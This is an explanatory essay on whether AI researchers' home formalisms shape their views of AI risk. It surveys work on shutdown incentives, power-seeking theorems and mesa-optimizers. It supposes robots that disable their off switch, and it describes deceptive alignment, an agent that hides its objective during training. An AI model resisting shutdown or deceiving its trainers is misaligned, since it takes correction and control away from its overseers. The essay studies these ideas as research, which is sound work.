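# How AI Researchers' Formal Training Shapes Their Models of AI Risk

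## Three ways of describing an agent, and the claim that they shape views of risk

Artificial intelligence researchers use several kinds of mathematics to describe an agent, which is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. In search and planning, the agent uses a model of the world to compare the outcomes of possible plans. In model-free reinforcement learning, it learns from experience which behaviour is rewarded, without using a model to predict what its actions will do. In Bayesian decision theory, it assigns probabilities to whatever it does not know, updates them on evidence, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. A researcher's home formalism is the kind of mathematics they trained in or used for their main early work.

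The same researchers disagree, often widely, about whether AI systems will have goals of their own and how dangerous they will be. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who puts it at effectively zero. One hypothesis is that a researcher's home formalism helps explain such gaps.

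### A robot, a person and a button

A robot in an office has to bring a cup of coffee from the kitchen to a desk. A person there can switch the robot off, and may do so. A button on the wall disables the switch. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a harsher version, in which the button switches off the person, in a 2019 exchange with LeCun and others, recorded as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The disabled switch comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote.

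The state is everything about the office that matters for what happens next: where the robot is, whether it has the coffee, whether it is on, and whether the switch still works. An action is something the robot can do in a given state, such as rolling forward, filling the cup or pressing the button. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, represents the environment with a transition model, written p(x′ | x, u), which gives the probability of moving to state x′ after taking action u in state x. That probability depends partly on the person, who might use the switch while the robot is still in the corridor.

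After each step the robot receives a number called the reward, which is 1 when the coffee reaches the desk and 0 otherwise. The value of a state is the total reward the robot can expect from that state onwards, so a robot leaving the kitchen with a full cup is in a high-value state even though it has received no reward yet. A policy is the rule, often a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to what it does. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process, the standard problem in reinforcement learning.

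A utility function ranks outcomes with numbers, and an agent has one in the technical sense if its choices maximize the expected value of those numbers. Engineers write a reward function, which is easily confused with a utility function, to score behaviour during training. The trained robot may not value what the reward function scores, and much of the argument about risk depends on whether it does. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, treats choosing a policy to maximize expected total reward as one instance of maximizing expected utility. At that level of abstraction, the three traditions share an equation, but they differ over what happens inside the robot.

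### How each robot comes to act

A planning robot has a model of the office. Before it moves, it uses the model to predict how each candidate plan would end, including the chance that the person uses the switch on the way. One plan might go straight to the kitchen and back, while another goes to the button first and then to the kitchen. The robot carries out the plan with the best predicted result. If the model includes the fact that the button disables the switch, the robot can evaluate the detour without ever having touched the button. Engineers can supply such a model or let the robot learn it. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes model-based reinforcement learning as two stages, first estimating the transitions and rewards from data and then planning with those estimates.

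A model-free robot learns by trial and error. In Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, it estimates how much reward will follow each action in each state, corrects the estimate after every step, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. In policy gradient methods, the learning algorithm directly adjusts the policy's parameters to increase reward. Either way, the robot learns to press the button only if it sometimes pressed it during training and those runs tended to earn more reward. If the person never used the switch in training, pressing the button only delayed the coffee, so training makes pressing it less likely if later reward counts for less.

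However, "model-free" describes only how the robot learned. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that a network trained by Q-learning could in principle have learned a planning procedure. So a researcher can know exactly how a robot was trained and still not know whether it plans.

The Bayesian robot begins with a prior, a set of probabilities over the things it is unsure of, such as whether the coffee machine is broken or whether the person is inclined to use the off switch. In the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied, the robot is also unsure how much the person would benefit from its next action. When the person reaches for the switch, the robot treats the movement as evidence that something may be wrong, such as the cup leaking on the carpet. They note that uncertainty about the benefit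 makes no difference in an ordinary Markov decision process, because an agent that can learn nothing more about its reward may as well act on the average of the possibilities. The uncertainty matters when a person has reasons for using the off switch, because the robot can learn about what she wants from her decision.

These descriptions overlap. A Bayesian robot still has to work out which action has the highest expected utility, and planning is the obvious way to do it. Exact calculation is rarely practical. Murphy calls the optimal solution "wildly intractable" when the agent sees only part of the world's state, so working systems approximate it. Many researchers have used more than one of these methods, so identifying someone's home formalism takes some judgment.

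### Four disputed terms

A threat model describes, step by step, how an AI system would come to cause serious harm. The term comes from cybersecurity, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) avoids it because it suggests an attacker, which some AI risks don't involve. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, divides a threat model into a development model of how people come to build powerful AI and a risk model of how that AI leads to catastrophe. In his undated slides *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, he finds that each of the familiar examples lacks one of these. The utility maximizer has a risk model, since its plans call for power, survival and resources, but no account of how anyone would build it. Deep reinforcement learning and language models have plausible development models but no risk model. *Clarifying AI X-risk*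 (2022), by Shah's colleagues on DeepMind's safety team, sorts threat models by technical cause and by path to catastrophe. The formalism a researcher trained in could plausibly influence their beliefs about the cause without settling their beliefs about the path.

Researchers still dispute threat models partly because there is little evidence for the individual steps. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, which are now well behind the frontier.

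A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for outputs scoring well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. In the office, the learning algorithm searches through possible settings of the robot's network. If it finds a network that itself searches through routes and ranks them by an internal score, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and its score may differ from the reward. Hubinger and colleagues, who coined the term, give the example of an agent trained in mazes where every door is red, which may learn to seek either doors or red things. They call the conditions that produce mesa-optimizers "very poorly understood" and leave open whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

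Goal-directedness is how well the pursuit of a goal explains or predicts a system's behaviour. Suppose a robot brings coffee to a desk. If someone moves the desk and the robot still gets the coffee there, "it is trying to deliver coffee" predicts more than a list of its turns would. Researchers disagree about whether goal-directedness can be measured. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such measures record how well a formal model fits a system and don't correspond to any objective quantity. For example, in a maze with no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese may look identical to one that wanders at random. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, are less pessimistic but want to look inside the system as well as at its behaviour, since an agent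 may fail because it lacks ability, or behave well in pursuit of some other goal.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would share subgoals such as staying switched on. For example, a robot needs to be on whether its goal is to deliver coffee, deliver post or clean floors. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the thesis but doubts how much it predicts, because an agent's options often can't be clearly ranked by power without knowing its final goals.

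*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that even if power would help with many goals, it does not follow that agents will pursue it, let alone to the point of catastrophe. For example, money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he does not rob banks to get it. He notes that many arguments linking the usefulness of power to its pursuit assume an agent that optimizes its goals in roughly the expected-utility sense. Readers trained in decision theory may be more likely to take that assumption for granted than those who have spent years watching model-free learners acquire odd habits.

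### The claim, and four ways it could come about

The weak form of the claim under test is that knowing which formalism a researcher trained in helps to predict whether they expect AI systems to have goals, resist being switched off and cause serious harm. The strong form is that the training caused those expectations. Someone who built planners might see the detour to the button as what any competent robot would do. A specialist in model-free learning might ask when the robot was ever rewarded for pressing the button, and a Bayesian might ask what the robot believes about the person with the switch.

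Training can shape professional judgment, at least in other lines of work. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) compares US federal judges' decisions before and after an intensive economics course that almost half of them took between 1976 and 1999. The course admitted judges first come, first served, which limits the chance that only those already persuaded attended. Ash and colleagues found that after the course, the judges used more economics language and ruled against regulatory agencies more often. This is good evidence that a formal way of thinking can change conclusions, but the study covers only judges, and meeting economists may have influenced them as well as the economics they learned.

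A link between training and views of AI risk could also arise because people choose fields that suit them, a selection effect. A student who already thinks of minds as calculating machines may enjoy decision theory for that reason, and would have held the same view of AI risk whatever they had studied. Sulik, Rim and colleagues (2025), in *Differences in psychologists' cognitive traits are associated with scientific divides*, surveyed 7,973 researchers in psychology and found that traits such as tolerance for ambiguity correlate with schools of thought. The parallel with AI researchers is suggestive at most. The response rate was 3%, according to the news site PsyPost, and a single survey cannot establish whether the traits came before the school of thought.

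Researchers may disagree about risk because they have different kinds of AI in mind. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, describes a "culture clash" between a "rational agents" school, which expects ruthless power-seeking AI, and people who see no such behavior in humans or current language models. He traces much of the clash to whether future AI will have something like the human drive for other people's approval. He says language models show signs of this drive because they imitate people, while reinforcement learning agents will lack it unless programmers put it in. As far as he can tell, the usual theory of utility maximizers doesn't allow for it at all. On this account, two researchers could agree about every type of system and disagree only about which one is coming. That can't be the whole explanation, because Byrnes says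 he and LeCun both expect something closer to reinforcement learning agents, yet they draw opposite conclusions about the danger.

The link may instead be social. Researchers pick up worries as well as methods from their supervisors, workshops and reading lists. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name, and the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Reading the arguments may cause concern, but people who are already concerned may also be more likely to read them. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through one Cambridge fellowship, so it is hard to separate the effect of what they studied from the effect of whom they studied with.

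The four explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | When the view appears | Two researchers judge the same fully specified system | A newcomer learns the formalism outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training shapes intuition | After the training | They still disagree | Tends to acquire the view |
| People choose fields that suit their views | Before the training | They still disagree | Keeps the view they came with |
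| Researchers expect different kinds of AI | When the forecast forms, and it moves with the forecast | Most of the disagreement disappears | Acquires the view only along with the forecast |
| A community passes on both method and view | After joining the community | They still disagree | Does not acquire the view |

Real cases will be harder to sort, because more than one explanation can be true at once. Years of work on planners may lead someone to forecast that future AI will plan. Their training would then shape their view of risk through the forecast, and they could honestly give either as the reason for that view.

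Some conclusions about risk can be explained by theory, without psychology. If a planner's assumptions imply that the robot presses the button, a researcher who accepts them and draws that conclusion has reasoned validly and shown no bias. Theory cannot settle whether real systems meet those assumptions. Published disputes help identify which assumption each side rejects, though they over-represent people who like arguing in public.

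Surveys reach many more people and can show whether researchers' views vary with their discipline. But Field sorted respondents by professional role, not by the mathematics they had trained in, and a survey taken at one time cannot show whether the training or the view came first. Career histories can show that order. A planning researcher who moved to deep learning and kept or dropped the old view is a small natural experiment, although each is a single case and the account often comes from the researcher.

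Experiments on trained systems mainly test whose predictions are right, for instance whether a network trained without a model of its environment learns to plan, or whether a system resists being shut down when that never happened in training. They can provide evidence about where beliefs about risk come from only when researchers who learned different formalisms look at the same result and one group changes its mind while the other does not.

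## What search and planning imply about goals, shutdown and learned optimizers

If the coffee robot is a planner, simple arithmetic is enough to determine whether it disables its off switch. The robot's Markov decision process usually also includes a discount, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the fraction of its value a reward keeps for each step the robot waits. The value of a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats from any starting state.

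### Solving the coffee robot

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and takes five steps to deliver, and there is a 1% chance that the person switches the robot off along the way. Pressing the button takes one extra step and removes that chance. The discount factor is 0.999, so each step of delay reduces the coffee's value by a thousandth.

A robot that goes straight for the coffee succeeds with probability 0.99 after five steps, which is worth 0.99 × 0.999⁵, or about 0.985. A robot that presses the button first is certain to succeed after six steps, which is worth 0.999⁶, or about 0.994. The optimal policy is therefore to press the button, even though the engineers gave the robot no reward for staying on.

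The five steps of the trip appear in both expressions and cancel out, so pressing the button is better if the discount, 0.999, is greater than the chance of being left on, 0.99, which it is. With a discount of 0.98, the robot would give up 2% of the coffee's value to avoid a 1% risk, so it would do better not to press. A longer detour has the same effect. With a discount of 0.999, the robot would take up to ten steps to reach the button, but not eleven.

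The engineers could also penalize the robot for pressing. It gains only about 0.009 by pressing, so any larger penalty removes the incentive. However, the penalty has to grow with the value of the coffee. If the coffee were worth 100, the penalty would have to exceed 0.9.

All of this assumes the robot's goal is to fetch a single cup. Suppose instead that it fetches one cup after another forever, taking five steps per cup, with a 1% risk of permanent shutdown on each trip. If it were shut down, it would then lose every later cup as well as the current one, so pressing is worthwhile even at a discount factor of 0.98.

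| Task | Discount | Value of pressing first | Value of going straight for the coffee | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cup | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.985 | Press |
| One cup | 0.98 | 0.886 | 0.895 | Don't press |
| One cup, penalty of 0.01 for pressing | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.985 | Don't press |
| Endless cups | 0.98 | 9.22 | 8.51 | Press |
| Endless cups | 0.999 | 199 | 66 | Press |

In the last case, a penalty would have to be worth more than 133 cups of coffee to change the robot's mind.

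The planning formalism gives a method for working out when a machine would resist shutdown, but it doesn't imply that machines do so in general. The answer depends on how patient the robot is, how long its job lasts, how likely the person is to use the switch and what else the reward function penalizes. It also depends on whether the robot's model includes the button and whether the robot treats the reward function as all that matters. Two researchers with the same training in planning could accept every line of the table and still disagree about risk, because one imagines an AI system with a short task and the other imagines one with an open-ended job. If training in planning makes people more worried, it may do so by making the patient, long-lived planner seem like the normal case.

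### The theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power

The coffee robot has one reward function, which I could have chosen to get the answer I wanted.

 
Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, dealt with this problem by asking what optimal policies have in common across many reward functions. They define the power of a state as the ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

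POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount, V*(s) is the value of an optimal policy starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out a reward that the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as the discount approaches 1. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being permanently off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the robot can either stay where it is or move to one other state and remain there, its current state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

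The theorem rests on a way of counting reward functions. Suppose a very patient robot can end up in one of three conditions: off, parked in the kitchen or parked at the desk. The rewards 0, 1 and 2 can be assigned to these conditions in six different orders. Being off gets the 2 in two of them, and the robot prefers to stay on in the other four.

If an assignment makes "off" the best ending, swapping the rewards of "off" and "kitchen" makes the kitchen the best ending. Every assignment that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, so shutdown can't be the best ending in a majority of assignments. This holds whatever the three rewards are. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that, for any starting reward function, the action is best in at least half of such rearrangements, leaving out ties.

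Their main theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that its policy is optimal for the average reward per step over an unlimited future. It also requires the larger set of long-run outcomes to contain a copy of the smaller set, meaning that swapping the labels of some pairs of states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger one. Neither set may share states with the other long-run outcomes worth pursuing. Shutdown often fits these conditions because it is a single state with no way out. In Pac-Man, for example, a player about to meet a ghost on the left can reach thousands of long-run outcomes by going another way, so most reward functions favour avoiding the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

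Turner and colleagues also proved a version that holds at every discount rate, but it needs symmetries that they describe as hard to satisfy. The average-reward version can't be used to predict what the robot that wants one cup will do, because the average reward from a single cup over an unlimited future is zero. It also predicts only where agents end up, not how they get there. A robot might pause in the middle of a room before moving on, and in one of the paper's examples, seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

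Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that more symmetries can make the tendency stronger. In one small example, the original theorem guaranteed that at least half of the rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown, and they proved that at least three-quarters do. They suggested that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

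Such fractions shouldn't be read as probabilities, because engineers don't assign rewards to states at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad develops this objection by replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. One could accept this and solve the shutdown problem by building a Dreamland. Or one could reply that a sophisticated agent would treat Dreamland much like being off, but this would concede that the number of states on each side is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

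The example shows how much the theorem's result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, though it doesn't refute the theorem. Thorstad adds that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about the agent. Someone who helps an old lady across the street would rob her if the values of the two outcomes were swapped, but that doesn't mean they help her by luck. How reassuring this is about AI depends on how reliably training produces the intended values, which the theorem doesn't model.

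Avoiding shutdown is also different from taking over. An agent that wants to save whales seeks power, in the theorem's sense, when it puts itself in a better position to save them. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be more useful for prediction when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

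### From optimal policies to trained ones

Nobody knows how to compute an optimal policy for a problem as large as running an office. Engineers instead train a network until it does well enough, and it may have learned behaviors that work in familiar situations but fail elsewhere. Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over.

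Turner and Tadepalli later extended the result to "retargetable" decision-makers, whose choices can be redirected from one set of outcomes to another by changing a parameter, such as the goal. These decision-makers can be far from optimal, but more settings of the parameter still lead them towards the larger set of outcomes than towards the smaller one.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent whose first choice between shutting down and staying on comes after training. The training rewards don't determine how the agent values situations it has never seen, so many different goals would have earned the same rewards. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has learned one of these goals, and prove that under some simplifying assumptions it is likely to avoid shutdown. So even if the coffee robot never tried to press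 the button during training, that would not be enough to show that it accepts being switched off.

But the proof starts from an agent that has learned a goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, points out that this replaces one idealization, optimality, with another, and that Turner himself later argued that reward is not what trained policies optimize. A researcher who already thinks of a trained network as pursuing a goal can use these theorems to work out what it would do about an off switch. The theorems don't give a researcher who thinks the network has only a collection of habits any reason to reconsider.

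### Why training might produce a planner

Hubinger and colleagues tried to explain why training might produce a network that plans, which they call a mesa-optimizer. The base objective is the score the training process uses, and the mesa-objective is the explicit score a mesa-optimizer uses in its internal search. Programmers choose the base objective but shape the mesa-objective only indirectly, because training keeps whatever performs well on the base objective.

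One reason to expect mesa-optimizers is that search copes well with variety. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model in which the training process has a fixed amount of optimization, P, to spend on N situations that each need a different policy. It can spend some of it, f(x), on making a network that does x units of search for itself, and divide the rest among the N situations. The network can devote all of its own search to whichever situation it faces, so the optimization applied to each one is:

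(P − f(x))/N + x

An extra unit of search is therefore worth having if the training process needs fewer than N units to produce it. If it needs 50, a robot that works in ten offices does better with ready-made habits, and one that works in a thousand does better with search. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions", including that no two situations have anything in common. Real offices have a lot in common, so habits are more useful there than they are in the model.

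They also argue that search is a compact way to store a complicated policy. A long list of turns will get a robot through one large maze, but a short path-finding procedure will get it through any maze. If training favours simple networks, it might find the general procedure even when the robot has been trained on only one maze. A network that has to predict people may also need to represent how they pursue goals, and it could then reuse that representation to pursue its own.

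Other considerations suggest that a trained network may not learn to search. Simple rules are enough to play perfect noughts and crosses, so a network gains nothing by searching in that game. Developers use much more computation to train a model than to run it once, which favours learning good rules during training over searching each time the model runs. Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a network through small adjustments, so it may never reach a search procedure that becomes useful only once most of its parts are in place. Hubinger and colleagues expected that penalising running time would discourage search and that letting a network store intermediate results would encourage it.

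If training produces a mesa-optimizer, its objective may be only a stand-in for the base objective. Suppose a robot trained to clean floors has the objective of collecting as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. During training, the easiest way to do this is to clean the floor, but when the robot later finds a potted plant, it vacuums up the soil. Such stand-ins can save computation. A child who cared only about passing on their genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce their chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain avoids stubbing their toe.

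### Deceptive alignment

The most worrying possibility in the paper is deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer performs well in training to protect a different objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an agent on a three-by-three grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as many times as possible. It will run five times, and the training process can modify it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B in the first run, training changes its objective, and it never goes there again. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it keeps its objective and can go to B in the remaining three, for three visits instead of one.

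This is a planning problem like the one with the button, in which the agent gives up reward now to prevent interference later. Whether that is worthwhile again depends on how patient the agent is. Three later visits are worth more than one immediate visit only if its discount factor from one run to the next is above about 0.68.

Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for deceptive alignment. First, the agent must have an objective that extends beyond the next change to its parameters, since otherwise it has no reason to protect that objective. Second, it must understand that training is selecting for some objective and have an idea of what that objective is. Third, it must expect the threat of modification to end, since otherwise it gains nothing by hiding its own objective. The agent could learn about its training from the information it needs for its work. For example, a system that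 forecasts technology stocks might read about how developers train AI.

They suspect that deceptive alignment could be easier to reach than genuine alignment. Once the agent understands the base objective and pretends to share it, its behaviour already scores well, so training puts little pressure on its goals to change. But they also say that deception might require more computation. The paper gives no probabilities for any of this, and a chain of plausible steps can still be unlikely as a whole. It does establish that good behaviour in training is weak evidence about an agent that meets all three conditions. Experiments are needed to find out whether real networks meet them.

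### Selection and control

The alignment researcher Abram Demski objected that the definition of a mesa-optimizer covers only one kind of optimization. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), he describes selection as a process that can try many candidates, get feedback on each and keep the best. Evolution and the algorithm that trains a neural network are both examples. A control process gets only one attempt. It acts, observes what happens and adjusts, but it can't go back and try a different action.

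A thermostat is a simple controller that measures the temperature, compares it with a target and turns the heating on or off, without considering alternative futures. Real thermostats store the target temperature, but Demski points out that a more complicated device could work similarly without representing its target in any one place. He thinks of plants as very complex thermostats, since they achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings with no apparent target stored inside them.

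His rocket is a harder case for the definition. A heat-seeking missile may use a simple model of the world to track its target and explicitly represent what it is supposed to hit. If it steers by a formula instead of comparing possible routes, it does no search and so has no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, though it is still dangerous to anyone in its path.

A chess program combines the two processes. It is a controller in the game because it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible continuations. Demski says that search inside a controller is the best way people know to build very powerful controllers, although he thinks systems start to look like agents before that point. He admits that his distinction is imprecise and that he is still somewhat confused about it.

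The distinction matters for threat models because a rocket-like network could do serious harm without planning to deceive anyone. A defender of the narrower definition can reply that formulas work for rockets because the task is simple. A rocket that had to choose its own target and evade countermeasures would find it much harder to succeed without comparing options.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, draws a different distinction in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021), between searching among real things and searching in a representation of them. Someone who compares rocks directly on a balance needs only the balance to work, but weighing each rock, entering the results in a spreadsheet and searching there can go wrong at every stage. Planning is a search in a map, so the coffee robot can discover the use of a button it has never pressed, but it will also walk to the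 wrong wall if its map is wrong.

### Does a dangerous system have to search?

Matthew Barnett took the objection further in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019). He argued that humans don't fit the definition, since people usually consider three or four alternatives at most, rely mainly on rules of thumb, and probably don't have an explicit objective function in their brains. Yet humans can be dangerous, so an AI system could also be dangerous without fitting the definition.

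In the discussion that followed, one of Hubinger's co-authors was willing to give up the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but he wanted to keep the claim that a system's own goals generally differ from the reward used to train it. This concession makes the argument apply to more systems, including those whose goals are only useful descriptions of their behaviour. Researchers might be able to find and check an explicit objective inside a network, but these systems may not contain one.

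Another commenter thought that Barnett was asking for too much. Three prisoners illustrate the objection. Alice spends every waking moment planning to escape. Carol never plans to escape, though she would walk out through an open door. Bob lives much like Carol but spends an hour a day on an escape plan. If the prison has five layers of security that each work 90% of the time and fail independently, Carol has a 99.999% chance of staying inside. Alice and Bob, however, will look for a way to make all five fail at once, so Bob is a security risk more like Alice than Carol. On this view, it doesn't matter that people mostly act on habit, because a small amount of planning towards a bad goal can be enough.

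In *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020), Barnett gave an example that involves no planning. A lunar lander learns to land on pads that are always red during training. It follows fixed rules, firing its thrusters one way if the red area is to the left and another way if it is to the right, and it never compares plans or scores outcomes. After training, the landing pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, so the lander flies competently to the crater.

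Hubinger replied that such examples work in simple environments, but that a system probably needs optimization to become capable enough to pose a serious risk, though he was "pretty uncertain" about this. Barnett had anticipated the objection by imagining an agent whose fixed rules call on powerful subroutines, such as one that proves theorems or finds the fastest route to Paris. These subroutines might search, but the mistake would still lie in the rules that decide when to use them. Hubinger considered this ordinary optimization with an objective that changes from case to case. Barnett answered that one can invent an objective for any system, even a calculator, but that doing so is useful only if it helps predict how the system will fail.

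The lander shows that goal misgeneralization is possible without search, but it is much weaker evidence about resistance to shutdown. None of the lander's rules covers a person reaching for a switch, so it would do nothing to stop them. A system without search could learn to disable its switch if doing so had been rewarded in training, or if a similar habit carried over. But it could defeat a safeguard it had never encountered, as Bob might, only if it had some way of working out what the safeguard does. Search therefore matters more to threat models that involve planned deception than to those that involve accidents.

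In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov argued that gradient descent does not tend to produce search. The compression argument for search assumes that training favors short programs. Vendrov replied that a neural network has a fixed amount of computation and memory, and that search uses up resources the network could devote to a better set of heuristics. He gave the example of a network limited to 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions at each step. The best use of that computation may be what he calls "a diffuse bundle of heuristics". He made an exception for problems with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, and he accepted that training might produce powerful controllers.

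Wentworth responded that Vendrov's idea of search was too narrow. In the discussion of Vendrov's post, he defined search as any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Listing the options and checking each one is a particularly inefficient way to do this. Human experts spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies, which Wentworth still counts as search. Vendrov called the same behaviour "not very search-like" because the experts evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities. Wentworth developed his case in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), arguing that some rules of thumb are useful across many problems and that search can break a problem into smaller problems of the same kind.

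Much of this exchange is about the meaning of a word. Both men think that capable systems will solve problems without checking every option, and the argument about the off switch requires only a system that can find a plan for a new problem. Vendrov's point about limited computation also applies less well to current language models, which can write out long chains of reasoning before they act. Because they can refer back to what they have written, they are no longer limited to the steps in a single pass through the network. Hubinger and colleagues expected stored intermediate results, among other things, to favour search. Researchers have since found that some networks also plan internally.

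Vendrov also offers an explanation for why people expect search. Programmers write short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's, and the shortest solution to a problem is often a search with a simple objective. He suggests that they then expect trained networks to work the same way. This is close to the claim that a home formalism shapes a researcher's picture of AI, though Vendrov offers it as a diagnosis and has no data on what programmers believe. He concludes that an agent trained from start to finish by gradient descent might be safer than an AI tool that writes conventional code, because the tool would have picked up the human habit of searching for whatever maximizes a simple, brittle objective.

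## What Bayesian decision theory implies about goals and deference

The theorems about planners assume an agent that already has a goal. Bayesian decision theory supports a more ambitious argument that any agent competent enough to avoid obvious waste will act as if it had a goal.

The theory rates an action by its expected utility, the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. Suppose the coffee robot could take a shortcut over a thick carpet. It estimates a 90% chance of delivering the coffee, with utility 1, and a 10% chance of spilling it, with utility −2. The shortcut's expected utility is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so the robot should take it unless another route has a higher expected utility.

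### The money pump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the best-known advocates of this argument. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), he uses pizza toppings to explain why an agent should choose by expected utility. Suppose a diner prefers pineapple to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion, and will pay a cent to swap a slice for a preferred one. Starting with mushroom, the diner pays one cent for pineapple, another for onion and a third for mushroom. The diner now has the original slice and three cents less, and a hundred rounds would cost $3. Yudkowsky's version charges for only one of the swaps, which is enough to make the diner lose money each round. No set of numbers can represent these preferences, because mushroom would have to score higher than itself.

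If the diner had refused every trade, they would have the same slice and more money. Trading is therefore a dominated strategy, meaning some alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none.

The Allais paradox is a subtler case that involves probabilities. Offered $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million, most people take the million. Offered a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million, most take the chance at $5 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that the utility of $1 million is more than 0.9 times that of $5 million, and the second implies that it is less than 0.9 times, so no utility function fits both choices.

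Yudkowsky turns this into a money pump too. If a coin lands heads, the player gets nothing; if it lands tails, the player gets whichever of the first two prizes a switch is set to. Before the toss, the player pays a cent to move the switch from the certain million to the 90% chance. After the coin lands tails, the player pays another cent to move it back.

Similar reasoning applies to beliefs. Someone who thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails would give up an apple for a promise of 0.8 apples whichever way it lands, because (0.6 + 0.7) × 0.8 is more than 1.

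### From coherence to goals

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro applies this reasoning to machines. He argues that goal-seeking systems will tend to model and improve themselves, and that self-improving systems will clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. A robot that notices it is wasting resources by going in circles has a reason to rewrite whatever causes this. Once it has a utility function, it also has a reason to protect that function. For example, a robot whose goal is to deliver coffee would deliver less of it if someone changed its goal to delivering post.

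Yudkowsky's version applies even to a machine with no utility function inside it. He imagines a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If the administrator pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, the same money could have saved more people. If no such change would save more lives, the administrator must be behaving as if each life had a consistent price, though he may never think of a number and might be horrified by the idea.

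A perfectly consistent AI would need far too much computation. Yudkowsky replies that people couldn't spot the remaining mistakes of a machine much more intelligent than they are, so it would still look to them like an expected-utility maximizer. Many people add that such a maximizer will seek resources and resist shutdown. Critics have disputed both this addition and the claim that consistency theorems imply expected-utility maximization.

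### Any behaviour maximizes something

Rohin Shah made the first of these objections in 2018. For any policy, one can define a utility function that gives the agent 1 point at every step where it does what that policy would do and 0 points otherwise. An agent that follows the policy then maximizes its utility perfectly. A robot whose motors follow a random number generator is a utility maximizer in this sense, and so is a coffee robot that lets a person switch it off. So someone who learns only that an AI can be described as maximizing expected utility has learned nothing about what it will do.

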